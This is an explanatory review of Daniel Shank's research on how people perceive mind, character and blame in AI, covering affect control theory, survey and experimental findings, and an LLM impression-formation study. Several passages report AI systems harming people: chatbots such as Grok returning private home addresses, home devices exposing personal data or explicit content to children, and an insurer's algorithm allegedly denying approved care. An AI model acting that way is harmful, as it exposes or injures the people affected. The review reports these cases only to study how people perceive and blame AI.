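# Daniel Shank's research on how people perceive mind, blame and companionship in AI

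## Shank's background and his early work on computers as social actors

Daniel B. Shank is a social psychologist at Missouri University of Science and Technology (Missouri S&T) who studies how people perceive and judge artificial intelligence. In a typical experiment, a person and a machine do the same thing, and Shank measures how much people's reactions differ. Missouri S&T's profile, *Daniel B. Shank*, lists judgments of morality, mind and uncertainty among his current projects, along with "affective impressions", meaning how good, strong or lively something feels to people. This research is evidence about what the public believes AI to be, and people act on those beliefs whether or not they are right. It doesn't settle whether an AI has a mind or deserves blame.

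Shank's CV at Missouri S&T lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Harding University (2003), a master's in artificial intelligence from the University of Georgia (2006) and a doctorate in sociology, also from Georgia (2012). He then held research fellowships in sociology in Alabama and in psychology in Melbourne, and joined Missouri S&T in 2016. His training in sociology explains much of his early work, in which he took sociological theories about dealings between people, such as bargaining, coercion and buying from a salesperson, and replaced one of the people with a computer. His 2018 study of blame and his book *The Machine Penalty* came later.

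### Computers as social actors

Shank's early work started from a 1990s finding known as "computers are social actors". Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to. In one well-known experiment from Nass's group, people who had just used a computer rated its performance more kindly when they entered the rating on that computer than on a different one, much as they might be kinder when rating a person to their face. In *An Affect Control Theory of Technology*, Shank (2010) interpreted the literature as showing that any minimal social cue, such as a few words of text or a social role for the machine, is enough to trigger this response.

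Shank, Burns and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?* that people can respond socially to a machine without believing it has a mind. Mind perception is a further judgment, which psychologists commonly divide into two dimensions. Agency is the perceived ability to think, plan and act. Experience is the perceived ability to feel, including to feel pain. People tend to see a baby as high in experience and low in agency, and a robot as having some agency but hardly any experience.

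Each dimension has a moral counterpart. People more readily see moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong and be held responsible, in something that seems able to choose its actions, and moral patiency, the capacity to be wronged, in something that seems able to suffer. Such judgments can also spread from one machine to others. In an experiment with 684 people, *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that bad conduct by one named AI changed how participants judged AIs in general, but bad conduct by one named human did not change how they judged humans in general.

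Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, complained that there was little research into the specific psychological processes behind people's social responses to computers. The social-actors finding also left open whether these responses are as strong as they would be toward a person, and whether they differ in kind. Shank needed a quantitative theory to answer those questions.

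### Affect control theory

The sociologist David Heise set out affect control theory in the 1970s. According to the theory, people in a culture share feelings about social labels such as "doctor" or "thief", and they act and interpret events to keep those feelings stable. Researchers measure the feelings on three scales: evaluation (how good or bad something seems), potency (how strong or weak) and activity (how lively or quiet). Each scale runs from −4 to +4, where 1 means "slightly", 2 "quite", 3 "extremely" and 4 "infinitely".

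The theory covers events in which an actor does something to someone, called the object. An observer first labels the actor, the behavior and the object. Each label calls up a lasting sentiment, which is the average rating people in the culture give it on each of the three scales. Each event therefore has nine ratings.

Then the event shifts the feelings. A doctor who insults a patient seems, for the moment, less good than doctors in general. These shifted feelings are the momentary impressions, and the theory predicts them with equations that researchers fitted to people's ratings of events between humans. In outline, the equation for how good the actor now seems looks like this:

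new evaluation of actor = c₀ + c₁ × (actor's evaluation) + c₂ × (behavior's evaluation) + c₃ × (behavior's evaluation × object's evaluation) + further terms

The c's are fitted constants. The product term makes the impression of the actor depend on the object of the act, so kindness to a villain reflects differently on the actor than kindness to a good person does.

The gap between the lasting sentiments and the momentary impressions is the deflection, as *Learning affective meanings that derives the social behavior* (2022) explains in a summary of the theory. Researchers compute it as the sum of squared differences over all nine numbers:

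D = Σ (fᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here f is a lasting sentiment and t is the matching momentary impression. D is small when the event felt ordinary and large when something seemed wrong, and the theory predicts that people will try to reduce a large D.

An example is the event "the computer coerces the customer". The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and are listed in the order evaluation, potency, activity.

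| Label | Lasting sentiment | Impression after the event | Squared differences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the computer | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 | −1.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 6.25 + 0.25 + 0 | 6.50 |
| coerces | −2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | −1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.25 + 0 + 0 | 0.25 |
| the customer | 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.0 | 0.25 + 1.00 + 0.25 | 1.50 |

The deflection is 8.25, and about three quarters of it comes from the gap between people's good opinion of computers and this one's bad behavior. The computer can reduce the deflection by making amends, such as refunding the customer, which raises its evaluation again. An observer can also reduce it by relabeling the computer as something like "a scam site". People's lasting sentiment toward scam sites is already bad, so the coercion is not surprising.

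### Extending the theory to technology

Heise's theory was about people, but in the 2010 paper Shank argued that it could also cover machines if people see their dealings with technology as social, give technologies shared labels, and broadly agree in their feelings about those labels. He thought the social-actors research had established the first condition and the second was close to obvious, since many devices have the label printed on them. To test the third, he ran a survey in 2008 in which 174 students at the University of Georgia each rated 40 items from a list of 80 technology terms.

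The students agreed fairly well about how good the technologies were, with about as much spread in their evaluations as in an earlier set of ratings for human identities. They agreed less about potency and activity. Among men, the average standard deviation for activity was 1.81 for technologies and 1.09 for human identities. Shank described the two sets as in "the same general range", which understates the difference in activity. The ratings still made sense. DVD players were rated higher than VCRs on all three scales, and cell phones higher than landlines. Owners and regular users mostly rated a technology higher than other people did, but the survey could not show whether using a technology made people like it or liking it made them use it.

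The paper left open whether the equations for events between humans would also predict impressions of machines. Shank, Hammond and Sajjad (2025) formally tested this fifteen years later in *Predicting Affective Impressions in Human-Computer Interaction*. They paired 55 technologies with human identities that people feel similarly about, such as a spam bot with a womanizer. Then 405 American adults read sentences in which a technology or its human counterpart helped, failed, pleased or disappointed a person, and rated the actor. The team counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within one point of the actual average rating.

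| Share of predictions within one point | Human actors | Technological actors |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 86.4% | 66.4% |
| Potency | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Activity | 87.3% | 77.2% |

The equations also work for technologies, though less accurately than for humans, and the drop in accuracy is largest for goodness. A one-point margin is also wide on a scale from −4 to +4. With a half-point margin, accuracy fell to about 35% for technologies and 45% for humans. The predictions were least accurate when a person did something physical to a machine, such as hitting a robot, where only 52% to 72% came within a point. The study didn't include ChatGPT or its rivals, but Shank and colleagues guessed that the theory might predict impressions of those systems better because they seem more humanlike.

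### Experiments with coercive computers and computer sellers

In laboratory experiments from the same period, Shank had people interact with a partner they believed was either a human or a computer. This was closer to dealing with a machine than rating words in a survey.

The first, *Perceived Justice and Reactions to Coercive Computers* (Shank, 2012), repeated a 1993 experiment on coercion by the sociologist Linda Molm. In her experiment, partners in an exchange could reward or punish each other, and one of them used punishment to extract rewards. Shank ran it with 121 participants and added a condition in which the partner was a computer. People resisted and retaliated against coercion from both kinds of partner, but less when the coercer was a computer. The results also supported his hypotheses about how just the treatment seemed. People may have retaliated less against computers because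 punishment seems pointless when its target did not choose to do harm, or because getting back at a machine is less satisfying.

For his dissertation, *Agency and Emotion in Interactions* (2012), Shank turned to commerce. In the experiment, 231 participants dealt over the internet with what they believed was a real business. He varied whether the firm's representative was a human or a computer, how the representative behaved, and how tightly the firm constrained it. Customers directed more of their emotion and future business, good or bad, at a computer representative than at a human one. Shank had expected them to treat a computer as a mere instrument and direct their feelings at the company behind it, but he concluded that computers shield the company.

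Two papers with very similar designs followed. In *Are Computers Good or Bad for Business?* (2013), Shank measured customers' emotions, impressions and willingness to buy again after they received a high- or low-quality product. Most reactions did not depend on whether the representative was a human or a computer, but two did. Customers saw the organization as more responsible and in control when it employed human representatives, which fits the shielding result. Product quality also had a weaker effect on several of the customers' emotions when the representative was a computer, so they were less pleased by a good product and less upset by a bad one.

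That second pattern is the idea behind Shank (2014), *Impressions of Computer and Human Agents After Interaction*. Shank proposed that a computer identity weakens the processes by which people form impressions, so the same event changes their impression of a computer less than their impression of a human. Participants believed they were buying products online from a real organization's representative. He varied product quality to change how good the representative seemed, and varied the organization's constraints on the representative to change how powerful it seemed. The constraints had a weaker effect on impressions of computers, as he predicted, but product quality affected impressions of computers and humans about equally.

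As Shank and colleagues restated the 2014 result in 2020, an unrestricted computer seemed less powerful than an unrestricted human, and a restricted computer seemed less powerless than a restricted human. The computer's ratings were closer to the middle in both cases, so "weakens" here does not mean that computers seem weak.

### Labels, tasks or years

Later results seem to differ from the early work. Shank, Bowen and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Are Perceived as Better, But Weaker, Than Artificial Intelligence*, wrote 59 roles in three versions each, for example "a product assembling employee", "a product assembling computer system" and "a product assembling artificial intelligence". Their 549 participants rated humans and computer systems as better than AIs, and humans as weaker and less active than either kind of machine. Placing the roles on a team did not change the ratings of goodness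 or power, but it raised humans' activity ratings enough to close the gap with the machines.

In *Moral Behaviour Alters Impressions of Humans and AIs on Teams* (2024), Shank, Dew and Sajjad ran four studies in which participants read about a team of two humans and two AIs competing at chess or esports, or writing poetry. One member had a chance to cheat and either cheated or stayed honest. Staying honest raised the perceived goodness of a human more than that of an AI, while cheating raised the perceived power of an AI more than that of a human. Impressions of the team as a whole did not differ systematically.

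In the 2014 study, a computer identity weakened impressions of power but did not affect impressions of goodness. In the 2021 study, participants saw machines as stronger than people and AIs as less good. The studies differed in the word used for the machine, what participants did, and the year.

The word explains much of the goodness result. In 2021 the same participants rated "computer systems" as better than "artificial intelligences" in the same roles, so neither time nor the kind of task can account for that gap. The 2020 survey of 25 general technology labels found a similar pattern. "A software program" scored 1.46 on goodness and "a bot" scored −0.38, the only negative score on the list, although people can use either term for the same chat program. The survey had only 59 respondents, but across the list, labels for autonomous or intelligent technology scored lower on goodness than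 labels for ordinary technology (0.96 against 1.60).

The labels explain much less of the difference in power ratings, because the 2021 participants rated both computer systems and AIs as more powerful than humans. The difference in task probably matters more. The 2014 participants had just dealt with a seller whose freedom Shank had varied, while the 2021 participants rated the names of roles without seeing anyone act in them. In the theory's terms, the 2014 ratings were momentary impressions and the 2021 ratings were close to lasting sentiments. The two findings can also both be true. In an invented example, a human seller scores 2 on potency when free and −2 when constrained, while a computer scores 1 and 0. Constraint changes the computer's score less, as in 2014, but the computer's average is higher, as in 2021.

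The 2024 result is harder to reconcile with the 2014 one, because good conduct now improved how good the machine seemed less than it did for the human. This is a guess, but the difference probably comes from the kind of conduct. A decent product reflects what the seller had in stock, while turning down a chance to cheat looks like a choice, and people may doubt that an AI made one. Cheating may make an AI seem powerful because it appears to have escaped its limits.

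ChatGPT appeared between the 2021 and 2024 studies, and its arrival probably made some difference. But none of these studies repeats an earlier one with the same words and the same task, so any effect of time can't be separated from the effects of other differences between them. Customers may well have soured on automation since Shank's 2013 experiment, which found "few differences". Noah Castelo and colleagues, whose work is the subject of the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023), found that people rated a service lower when they merely thought a bot was providing it, mostly because they assumed that automation was there to benefit the company. However, their experiment differed from Shank's and used different bots.

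### Language models as perceivers

In 2025 Shank helped apply affect control theory in the other direction, to study how AI systems form impressions of people. *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions*, by Ala Tak, Anahita Bolourani, Shank and Jonathan Gratch, appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling in Montreal that October. Tak (2025) explained in *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* that the team generated nearly 26,000 social events, each with an actor, a behavior and an object, had several language models form impressions of them, and compared the results with the theory's predictions.

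According to the summary of *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions*, which looked at gender impressions in particular, the models' impressions depended mostly on who the actor was, and little on what the actor did or to whom. In the invented example above, such a model would rate the computer that coerced the customer about as favorably as one that helped. *Artificial Impressions* (2025), a separate study of language models, uses "impressions" for perceptions of individuals and "stereotypes" for perceptions of groups, so in its terms a model that relies only on the actor's label is using something close to a stereotype.

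The team also asked whether alignment training helps, in which developers use example answers and human feedback to tune a model toward responses that people prefer. The training had no consistent effect. Some models became more extreme in their preferences, others moved further from the theory's predictions, and Tak called the shifts difficult to predict. Tak worries about settings such as hiring and health care, where a model may be evaluating people without anyone having asked it to.

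The study compared the models with the theory's predictions, which are sometimes wrong themselves. In the 2025 test with technologies, the theory's predictions for human actors missed the real ratings by more than a point 13% to 39% of the time, depending on the scale. Small gaps between a model and the theory therefore mean little. Ratings that barely depend on what the actor did are a much bigger departure from the theory, and harder to explain by errors in its equations. The models were GPT-4 and relatives of Meta's LLaMA-3, both several generations old by late 2026, so the result may not hold for the systems people use now.

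## When people see a mind in AI, and how they react

In his laboratory experiments, Shank chose the machine and wrote the situation. To learn about the machines people meet in ordinary life, he and his students asked people to describe their own encounters. Shank, Graves and colleagues (2019) analyzed 266 of these accounts, in which an AI seemed to have a mind, in *Feeling Our Way to Machine Minds*.

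### Encounters with an AI that seemed to have a mind

The accounts come from two online surveys of Americans in April and July 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Shank and Gott (2019) published the data and described the method in *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence*. Participants read about an "artificial agent", which the researchers defined broadly to include apps, bots and devices as well as robots. The encounter could be the participant's own or a friend's or relative's.

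Each participant picked one of four prompts and wrote about an encounter that fit it. The April prompts dealt with agency (thinking and acting) and the July prompts with experience (feeling).

| Survey | What the prompt asked about | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| April | An AI doing something unexpected or surprising | 63 |
| April | An AI controlling resources, information or an outcome | 46 |
| April | An AI acting on its own memory of the past | 30 |
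| April | An AI making sophisticated decisions or plans | 20 |
| July | Someone mistaking an AI for a human | 50 |
| July | An AI with human-like physical features | 22 |
| July | An AI expressing its own desires or beliefs | 21 |
| July | An AI that seemed to feel pain, pleasure or distress | 14 |

The prompts about planning, memory, desire and feeling come directly from the standard questionnaires on mind perception. The other four describe situations that tend to make people see a mind, and about two thirds of the accounts came from those four. Only 14 people wrote about an AI that seemed to feel something.

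The surveys initially produced 310 coherent answers. Three student coders independently judged whether each involved an AI, described a personal interaction and fit the prompts. They agreed on 84% of the answers, and two more researchers settled the rest.

Sorting the AIs was harder. One coder found 76 types, but three others using them agreed less than half the time because the types overlapped (a game AI can run on a smart device, for example). The first coder then reduced the list to eight groups: smart devices, smart assistants, software, game AIs, robots and other machines, bots, customer service and a catch-all. Another coder listed the emotions in each account, including ones the writer only implied. Each list therefore depends heavily on one coder's reading.

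Most participants reported feeling emotions, including surprise, amazement, happiness, disappointment, amusement, unease and confusion. They often felt these emotions when an AI produced extraordinary results, filled an important social role or acted like a human. Shank and colleagues argued that emotion is part of how people come to see a mind in a machine, because people have to reconcile their idea of a programmed device with behavior that suggests a human-like mind. Shank told the news service of his university, Missouri S&T, that such encounters "ultimately reveal more about us as humans" (*S&T researcher examines if AI have a mind of their own*, 2020).

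That explanation is plausible, but the surveys are weak evidence for it. Nearly a quarter of the participants had chosen a prompt that asked for something surprising, so some of the surprise came from the prompt. People also remember emotional events better than dull ones. A fair test would compare these encounters with memorable ones in which the AI did not seem to have a mind, such as a navigation app finding a brilliant shortcut.

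Participants were also cautious in their ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave "can plan actions" an average of 3.29 in April and 3.42 in July, but "can experience emotional pain or pleasure" only 1.48 and 1.92. "Has a mind of its own" averaged 2.26 and 2.53, below the midpoint, even though people had chosen these encounters because the AI seemed to show signs of a mind. The surveys differed most on "has a personality", which averaged 2.15 in April and 3.25 in July, when many participants were describing an AI that someone had mistaken for a human.

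### Wrongs that people had witnessed

Shank and Gott (2020), in *Exposed by AIs! People Personally Witness Artificial Intelligence Exposing Personal Information*, used the same approach to study wrongdoing. They drew on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral violations into six kinds: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion (of authority), degradation and oppression. Participants chose one of six prompts, one for each kind, and described an interaction with an AI that they had witnessed. The prompts asked either about a victim or about an AI that seemed to act immorally.

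In 31% of the accounts an AI had exposed someone's personal information, and in 20% it had exposed people, often children, to nudity, pornography, violence or profanity. Information leaked to colleagues, people close to the participant or the internet, either because devices shared data or someone was near an audio device, or by accident. Audio devices also featured in the stories about unwanted content, as did AIs that seemed to be acting on purpose. These accounts mostly fell under the moral foundations of purity and liberty, which here included privacy.

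Shank and Gott concluded that research on AI ethics should pay more attention to everyday gadgets, not only to dilemmas such as whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. That seems right. They also suggested that these stories were prominent because such exposures happen often on home devices, but the study can't establish that, because the 31% is a share of stories, not of users or interactions. It leaves out people who had no story to tell, and those who had several presumably told the one that struck them most.

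People can also report only what they notice. If 50 of 100,000 smart speakers play something obscene, all 50 families could describe it. But when a biased loan program turns down thousands of applicants, perhaps none of them will know that an AI did anything wrong. Recalled cases can still show which events people recognize as wrongs and how those events come about, provided the accounts are true.

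Chatbots have since become another way to expose people's personal information. The privacy group EPIC described a test in which Futurism writers gave Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok reportedly returned correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of them. Unlike the 2020 figures, this result is a rate, though for a small group that the writers picked. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude leak personal data* (2026) relayed an MIT Technology Review investigation which found that chatbots give strangers who ask real phone numbers and home addresses from old or obscure web pages.

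### Judging an AI's character

People can call an event involving an AI wrong without thinking badly of the AI's character. *Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, North and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 613 and 584 participants. Each scenario showed a human or an AI behaving well or badly in a matter of truth, justice, fear, wealth or honor. Participants judged the AI's character less strongly than the human's, whether the behavior was good or bad. For example, they saw an honest AI as less honest than an honest person, and a dishonest AI as less dishonest than a dishonest person.

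The team then tested whether perceived mind explained the difference, using mediation analysis. The method splits the explanation into two steps and multiplies them:

indirect effect = a × b

Here, *a* is how much less mind people see in the AI than in the human, and *b* is the strength of the association between perceived mind and a firmer judgment of character. Agency and experience both explained part of the difference, but experience explained more.

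This is a little surprising, because theorists of mind perception usually tie the capacity to do right or wrong to agency. Perhaps people think virtue requires feeling, since courage means little in something that can't be afraid. The result could also arise if people see a larger gap between AI and humans in experience than in agency. Suppose an AI scores 3 points below a human on experience and 1 point below on agency, and each point lowers its character rating by 0.2. The indirect effects are then 0.6 and 0.2, even though people give experience and agency equal weight.

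Other evidence suggests that perceived mind only partly explains moral judgments of AI. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 Americans rate 14 AIs and 12 other things, from rocks to adult humans. Perceived mind and moral judgments were correlated across the AIs, but the rankings differed. Cicero, Meta's AI for playing the board game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AIs on agency but fairly low on moral agency, on which a self-driving Tesla ranked first.

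The mediation results from the 2021 experiments also don't establish that perceived mind caused the judgments of character, because the experiments varied who acted and only measured how much mind people saw. Something else about AIs could have affected both. A stronger test varies how much mind people see in the same machine.

### Autonomy and sentience

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. Shank's three co-authors, Janet Pauketat, Aikaterina Manoli and Jacy Reese Anthis, are affiliated with the Sentience Institute, a think tank. The team defined autonomy as the capacity to self-govern and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. Autonomy is close to agency and sentience is close to experience, but the team treats sentience as narrower than experience, which can also include bodily states such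 as hunger.

The team first ran three pilot studies with 374 people. In one, 124 participants defined autonomy in terms of independence, freedom and control, and sentience in terms of feeling, thinking and awareness. Another 100 ranked the capacities that go with each word, and free will came up under both. The last 150 tried out the descriptions that the team planned to use.

The four main experiments had 2,702 participants, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance. Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks things up. When described as autonomous, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze came in and stopped its calculations to read about wind. When described as sentient, it felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze. In matched versions, it lacked these abilities. Participants then read that Corion's boss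 had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped.

Experiment 1 (254 people) varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 (256 people) varied only sentience. The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Effect of autonomy (Experiment 1) | Effect of sentience (Experiment 2) |
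|---|---|---|
| Corion seems autonomous | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| Corion seems sentient | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Corion seems to have a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AIs are harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

The descriptions greatly changed what people thought of Corion, but had much less effect on what they thought of AIs in general. People who read only that Corion had feelings also assumed it was more autonomous. Describing Corion as autonomous had a smaller effect on how sentient people thought it was.

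Sentience affected perceived mind more than autonomy did, partly because participants rated whether Corion had feelings as part of the mind scale, and those in the sentience conditions had just read that it did. Every version of Corion could also do calculations and solve problems, which probably left less room for autonomy to raise the ratings of its thinking.

Experiments 3 (741 people) and 4 (1,451 people) combined the descriptions, presenting Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. People saw the most mind in Corion when it was described as both. They gave the least moral consideration when it was described as neither, but in Experiment 4 they gave AIs with both capacities no more consideration than AIs with one.

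Only Experiments 3 and 4 support the claim that sentience raises moral consideration more than autonomy does. In Experiment 3, sentience accounted for about 4% of the variation in whether people thought AIs deserve good treatment, and autonomy accounted for 1%. In Experiment 4, each accounted for about 2%, with sentience slightly ahead.

Autonomy made AIs seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, though only barely in the last and largest. Sentience made them seem more harmful in Experiment 2 but not in Experiments 3 or 4. Pauketat and colleagues suspect that participants in Experiment 2 assumed the sentient AI was also autonomous and were reacting to that. The later experiments' descriptions of Corion stated whether it was autonomous, so its sentience no longer implied autonomy.

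The results on policy show no consistent pattern. Autonomy never changed support for bans on advanced AI. Sentience raised support in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and had no effect in Experiment 4. The team noted that Experiment 3 took place after ChatGPT's release, when the news about AI was different, and that its explicit labels might have clashed with people's own idea of sentience. Experiment 4 dropped the labels, but the increase seen in Experiment 2 did not return. Reading about one assistant probably doesn't tell people much about what governments should ban.

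The team averaged 42 effects from the four experiments and found a d of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. Sentience still had the larger average effect when the team left out the ratings of Corion's autonomy and sentience. But 0.90 is not a good measure of how much sentience changes people's attitudes, because it includes the checks that participants had taken in the descriptions, which produced values around 3. Across the four outcomes about AIs in general in the first two experiments, the average effect was 0.29 for autonomy and 0.28 for sentience.

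### From written descriptions to daily use

Corion is fictional, and participants read a description that stated what it could feel. ChatGPT users have to infer any feelings from the conversation, and most people seem not to. Participants in a study by Ladak and colleagues rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. However, they were also judging from a description, which was two sentences long and came with a picture. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts.

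The Corion experiments probably show the direction of people's reactions better than their size. In Experiment 2, the description raised perceived sentience by 63 points on a 100-point scale, but moral attitudes moved by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. A few exchanges with a chatbot presumably raise perceived sentience much less. Months of daily conversation might have a larger effect, or might affect people through attachment and habit, which a one-page story can't create.

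Questionnaires may also miss some cases where people attribute a mind to an AI, because people are not always aware of doing so while they use it, according to *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*. Casual remarks can reveal some of these cases, but they are hard to interpret. In interviews for *WatchGuardian*, a study of a smartwatch system that reminds people to stop habits such as lip-biting, several users said the AI version had a presence or a soul. One said it was "even like my mom". Another said that reminders from a simpler, rule-based version felt "just like a machine". These may be figures of speech, and the same users might well have given the watch only 2 out of 5 on a questionnaire asking whether it had a mind of its own.

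Even people who know exactly what is inside a machine talk about it as if it had a mind. In *Warrior Bot, Relational Bot, Blameworthy Bot*, Shank, Sunkpal and colleagues (2026) used field notes, interviews and surveys to study a student team as it designed, built, tested and competed with a combat robot. The students presented the robot to competitors, spectators and sponsors as a warrior. Among themselves, they sometimes treated it like a child or a pet, which let them feel closer to it, and sometimes as a set of parts, which let them feel more detached. They treated it as having a mind when that suited them and stopped when it didn't. They shifted blame in the same way, blaming the robot, one of its parts or somebody else depending on whether they thought the robot was performing as they had designed it. The study followed only one team, so other designers may behave differently.

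## Who people blame when AI does wrong

Shank's studies of whom people blame when an AI does wrong depend on a distinction between judging an act wrong and blaming whoever did it. If a toddler hits a baby, most people would call the hitting wrong but put little blame on the toddler.

### AI wrongdoing in the news

In *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, Shank and DeSanti (2018) used seven real events reported in the media. In one, an AI judging a beauty contest chose mostly light-skinned winners, and the media portrayed it as racist. Shank and DeSanti varied whether the violation occurred and whether the description included information about the AI's algorithm.

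Participants were more likely to report a moral violation when the bad outcome occurred, and also when they read about the algorithm. Even among those who read about the bad outcome, only 43.5% were sure one had occurred. Some of the others may have seen a technical fault, though that is a guess.

The bad outcome also led participants to rate the AI's wrongness higher, but not that of the organization, the programmer or the users. This shows which rating rose, not which was highest, so it doesn't establish that people blame the AI most. For example, participants might rate the organization's wrongness 4 out of 5 whoever wins the contest, because they object to judging beauty by algorithm at all. If the AI's rating rose from 2 to 3 when the winners were mostly light-skinned, it would still be lower than the organization's.

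Participants saw the AI as moderately aware, intentional and responsible. Those who saw more mind in it also attributed more intention and wrongness to it. Explaining the algorithm slightly increased perceived mind, but the effect was only borderline significant.

### Shared decisions and the scapegoating worry

People and AIs often make decisions together. In *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?*, Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019) rewrote four real scenarios in which an AI had caused a violation. In the rewritten versions, the decision came from an AI alone, a human alone, a human monitoring an AI, or a human receiving an AI's recommendation.

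Participants faulted the monitoring human less than the human who decided alone or the one who received a recommendation. They faulted the AI about equally in every arrangement. In both shared arrangements, they faulted the AI less than the human and thought the violation more permissible for the AI.

Shank and colleagues warned that people could exploit this by using AIs as scapegoats. A manager who personally rejects every applicant from a certain neighborhood can expect full blame. If the manager instead has an AI make the same decisions and only monitors it, people will probably blame the manager less, and nobody can punish the AI.

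The experiment supports part of this argument. People faulted the monitoring human less, but they didn't fault the AI more, so total blame seems to have fallen. Blaming the monitor less may also be fair, because a monitor does less than someone who makes the decision. The study measured how observers judge these arrangements, so it can't show whether managers set them up to escape blame.

*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. Families of deceased patients allege that an algorithm called nH Predict systematically denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew of a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. The two sides disagree about whether the AI made the decisions or advised the people who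 did. If the 2019 results carry over, the company's account would not make the public judge its reviewers more gently, because participants judged humans who received an AI's recommendations more harshly than humans who monitored an AI.

### The theory of blame

To explain why people blame machines less, Shank used a 2014 theory of blame by the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe. According to the theory, an observer who thinks someone caused a violation next considers whether it was intentional. If so, the observer considers the person's reasons, and good reasons reduce the blame. If not, the observer considers whether the person had an obligation to prevent the outcome and was able to do so, and blames them less if either was missing.

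If a smart speaker plays an obscene song to a child, most people would presumably say that the speaker didn't intend any harm. The next questions are whether it had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it could have done so. A speaker with no filter gets little blame because it could hardly have prevented the harm, while the company could have prevented it by including a filter.

Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, tested the theory on all six kinds of moral violation. They adapted published scenarios about people for machines. For their second study, they rewrote the machine versions with human actors, so that each pair differed in little except the actor. In one pair, a robot or a person at a morgue leaves a spare battery on a dead body. Each of the 281 participants read six scenarios, one for each kind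 of violation, either all about machines or all about humans.

| Average judgment in the second study | Artificial agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.56 |
| Blame (out of 5) | 2.34 | 3.88 |
| Ability to change the outcome (out of 4) | 2.01 | 3.60 |
| Share of acts that seemed intentional | 44.2% | 81.7% |

Participants rated the acts almost equally wrong, but the gap in blame was about ten times as large as the gap in wrongness. They also called 44% of the machines' acts intentional. The wording probably contributed to this, since some scenarios described a machine offering a bribe or favoring a team.

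Maninger and Shank then used regression to see how much of the gap in blame the theory could explain. In outline, their model was:

blame = β₁ × (actor is a machine) + β₂ × ability + β₃ × intention + β₄ × good reasons + β₅ × responsibility + β₆ × wrongness

Each β is a standardized coefficient, which gives the change in blame, in standard deviations, when that factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Ability had the largest coefficient, 0.481, and being a machine had a coefficient of −0.072. Without the other factors, the machine coefficient would be roughly −0.47, estimated from the paper's statistical test of the raw gap, so those factors account for about 85% of the difference. People blame machines less mostly because they think the machine could not have changed the outcome and did not mean to cause it.

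That conclusion is somewhat uncertain because participants rated ability and intention after assigning blame. Some may have chosen ratings that justified the blame.

With the same controls, machines received less blame than humans for betrayal (−0.119) but more for unfairness (0.126). The unfairness result means that people would blame a machine more than a human if they thought the two had equal ability and intention, which they usually don't. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book of similar comparisons, reports that people judged humans more harshly in scenarios about unfairness, mostly because they saw a difference in intention. The two results are compatible because the book's comparison doesn't control for that difference.

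According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, blame depends more on ability and intention when the actor is a machine, for every violation except harm. The regression results show the opposite for ability. Thinking that a machine could have changed the outcome increased blame less than thinking the same of a human (the difference had a coefficient of −0.374). One possible reason is that even a capable machine has an owner people can blame instead. Overall, intention had about the same effect on blame for machines and humans, with a larger effect for machines only in the unfairness scenarios.

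### Whether harm is an exception

Maninger and Shank also concluded that when an AI directly harms someone, people blame it about as much as they would blame a human. They based this on a coefficient for harm (−0.052) that was not statistically significant, but that isn't evidence of equal blame, especially in a regression with only 279 ratings. The coefficients for degradation (−0.004) and oppression (−0.011) were even closer to zero, so harm doesn't stand out on this measure.

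The comparison also controls for ability and intention, which are most of the reasons people blame machines less. Someone who reads about an accident in the news doesn't adjust for them. According to the paper's summary, people blamed machines less across the moral foundations. Participants rated the harmful acts as significantly more wrong when a human did them.

For the five violations other than harm, a more wrongful act added less blame for a machine than for a human. For harm, this difference was small and not significant, but that doesn't show that harm differs from the other five. The harm scenarios were also mild. In two of them a machine insulted a woman's appearance, and in the third a robot jabbed a dog. Serious physical harm might produce a clearer exception, since people in *How Humans Judge Machines* judged machines more harshly than humans in scenarios involving physical harm.

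### Real encounters with human counterparts

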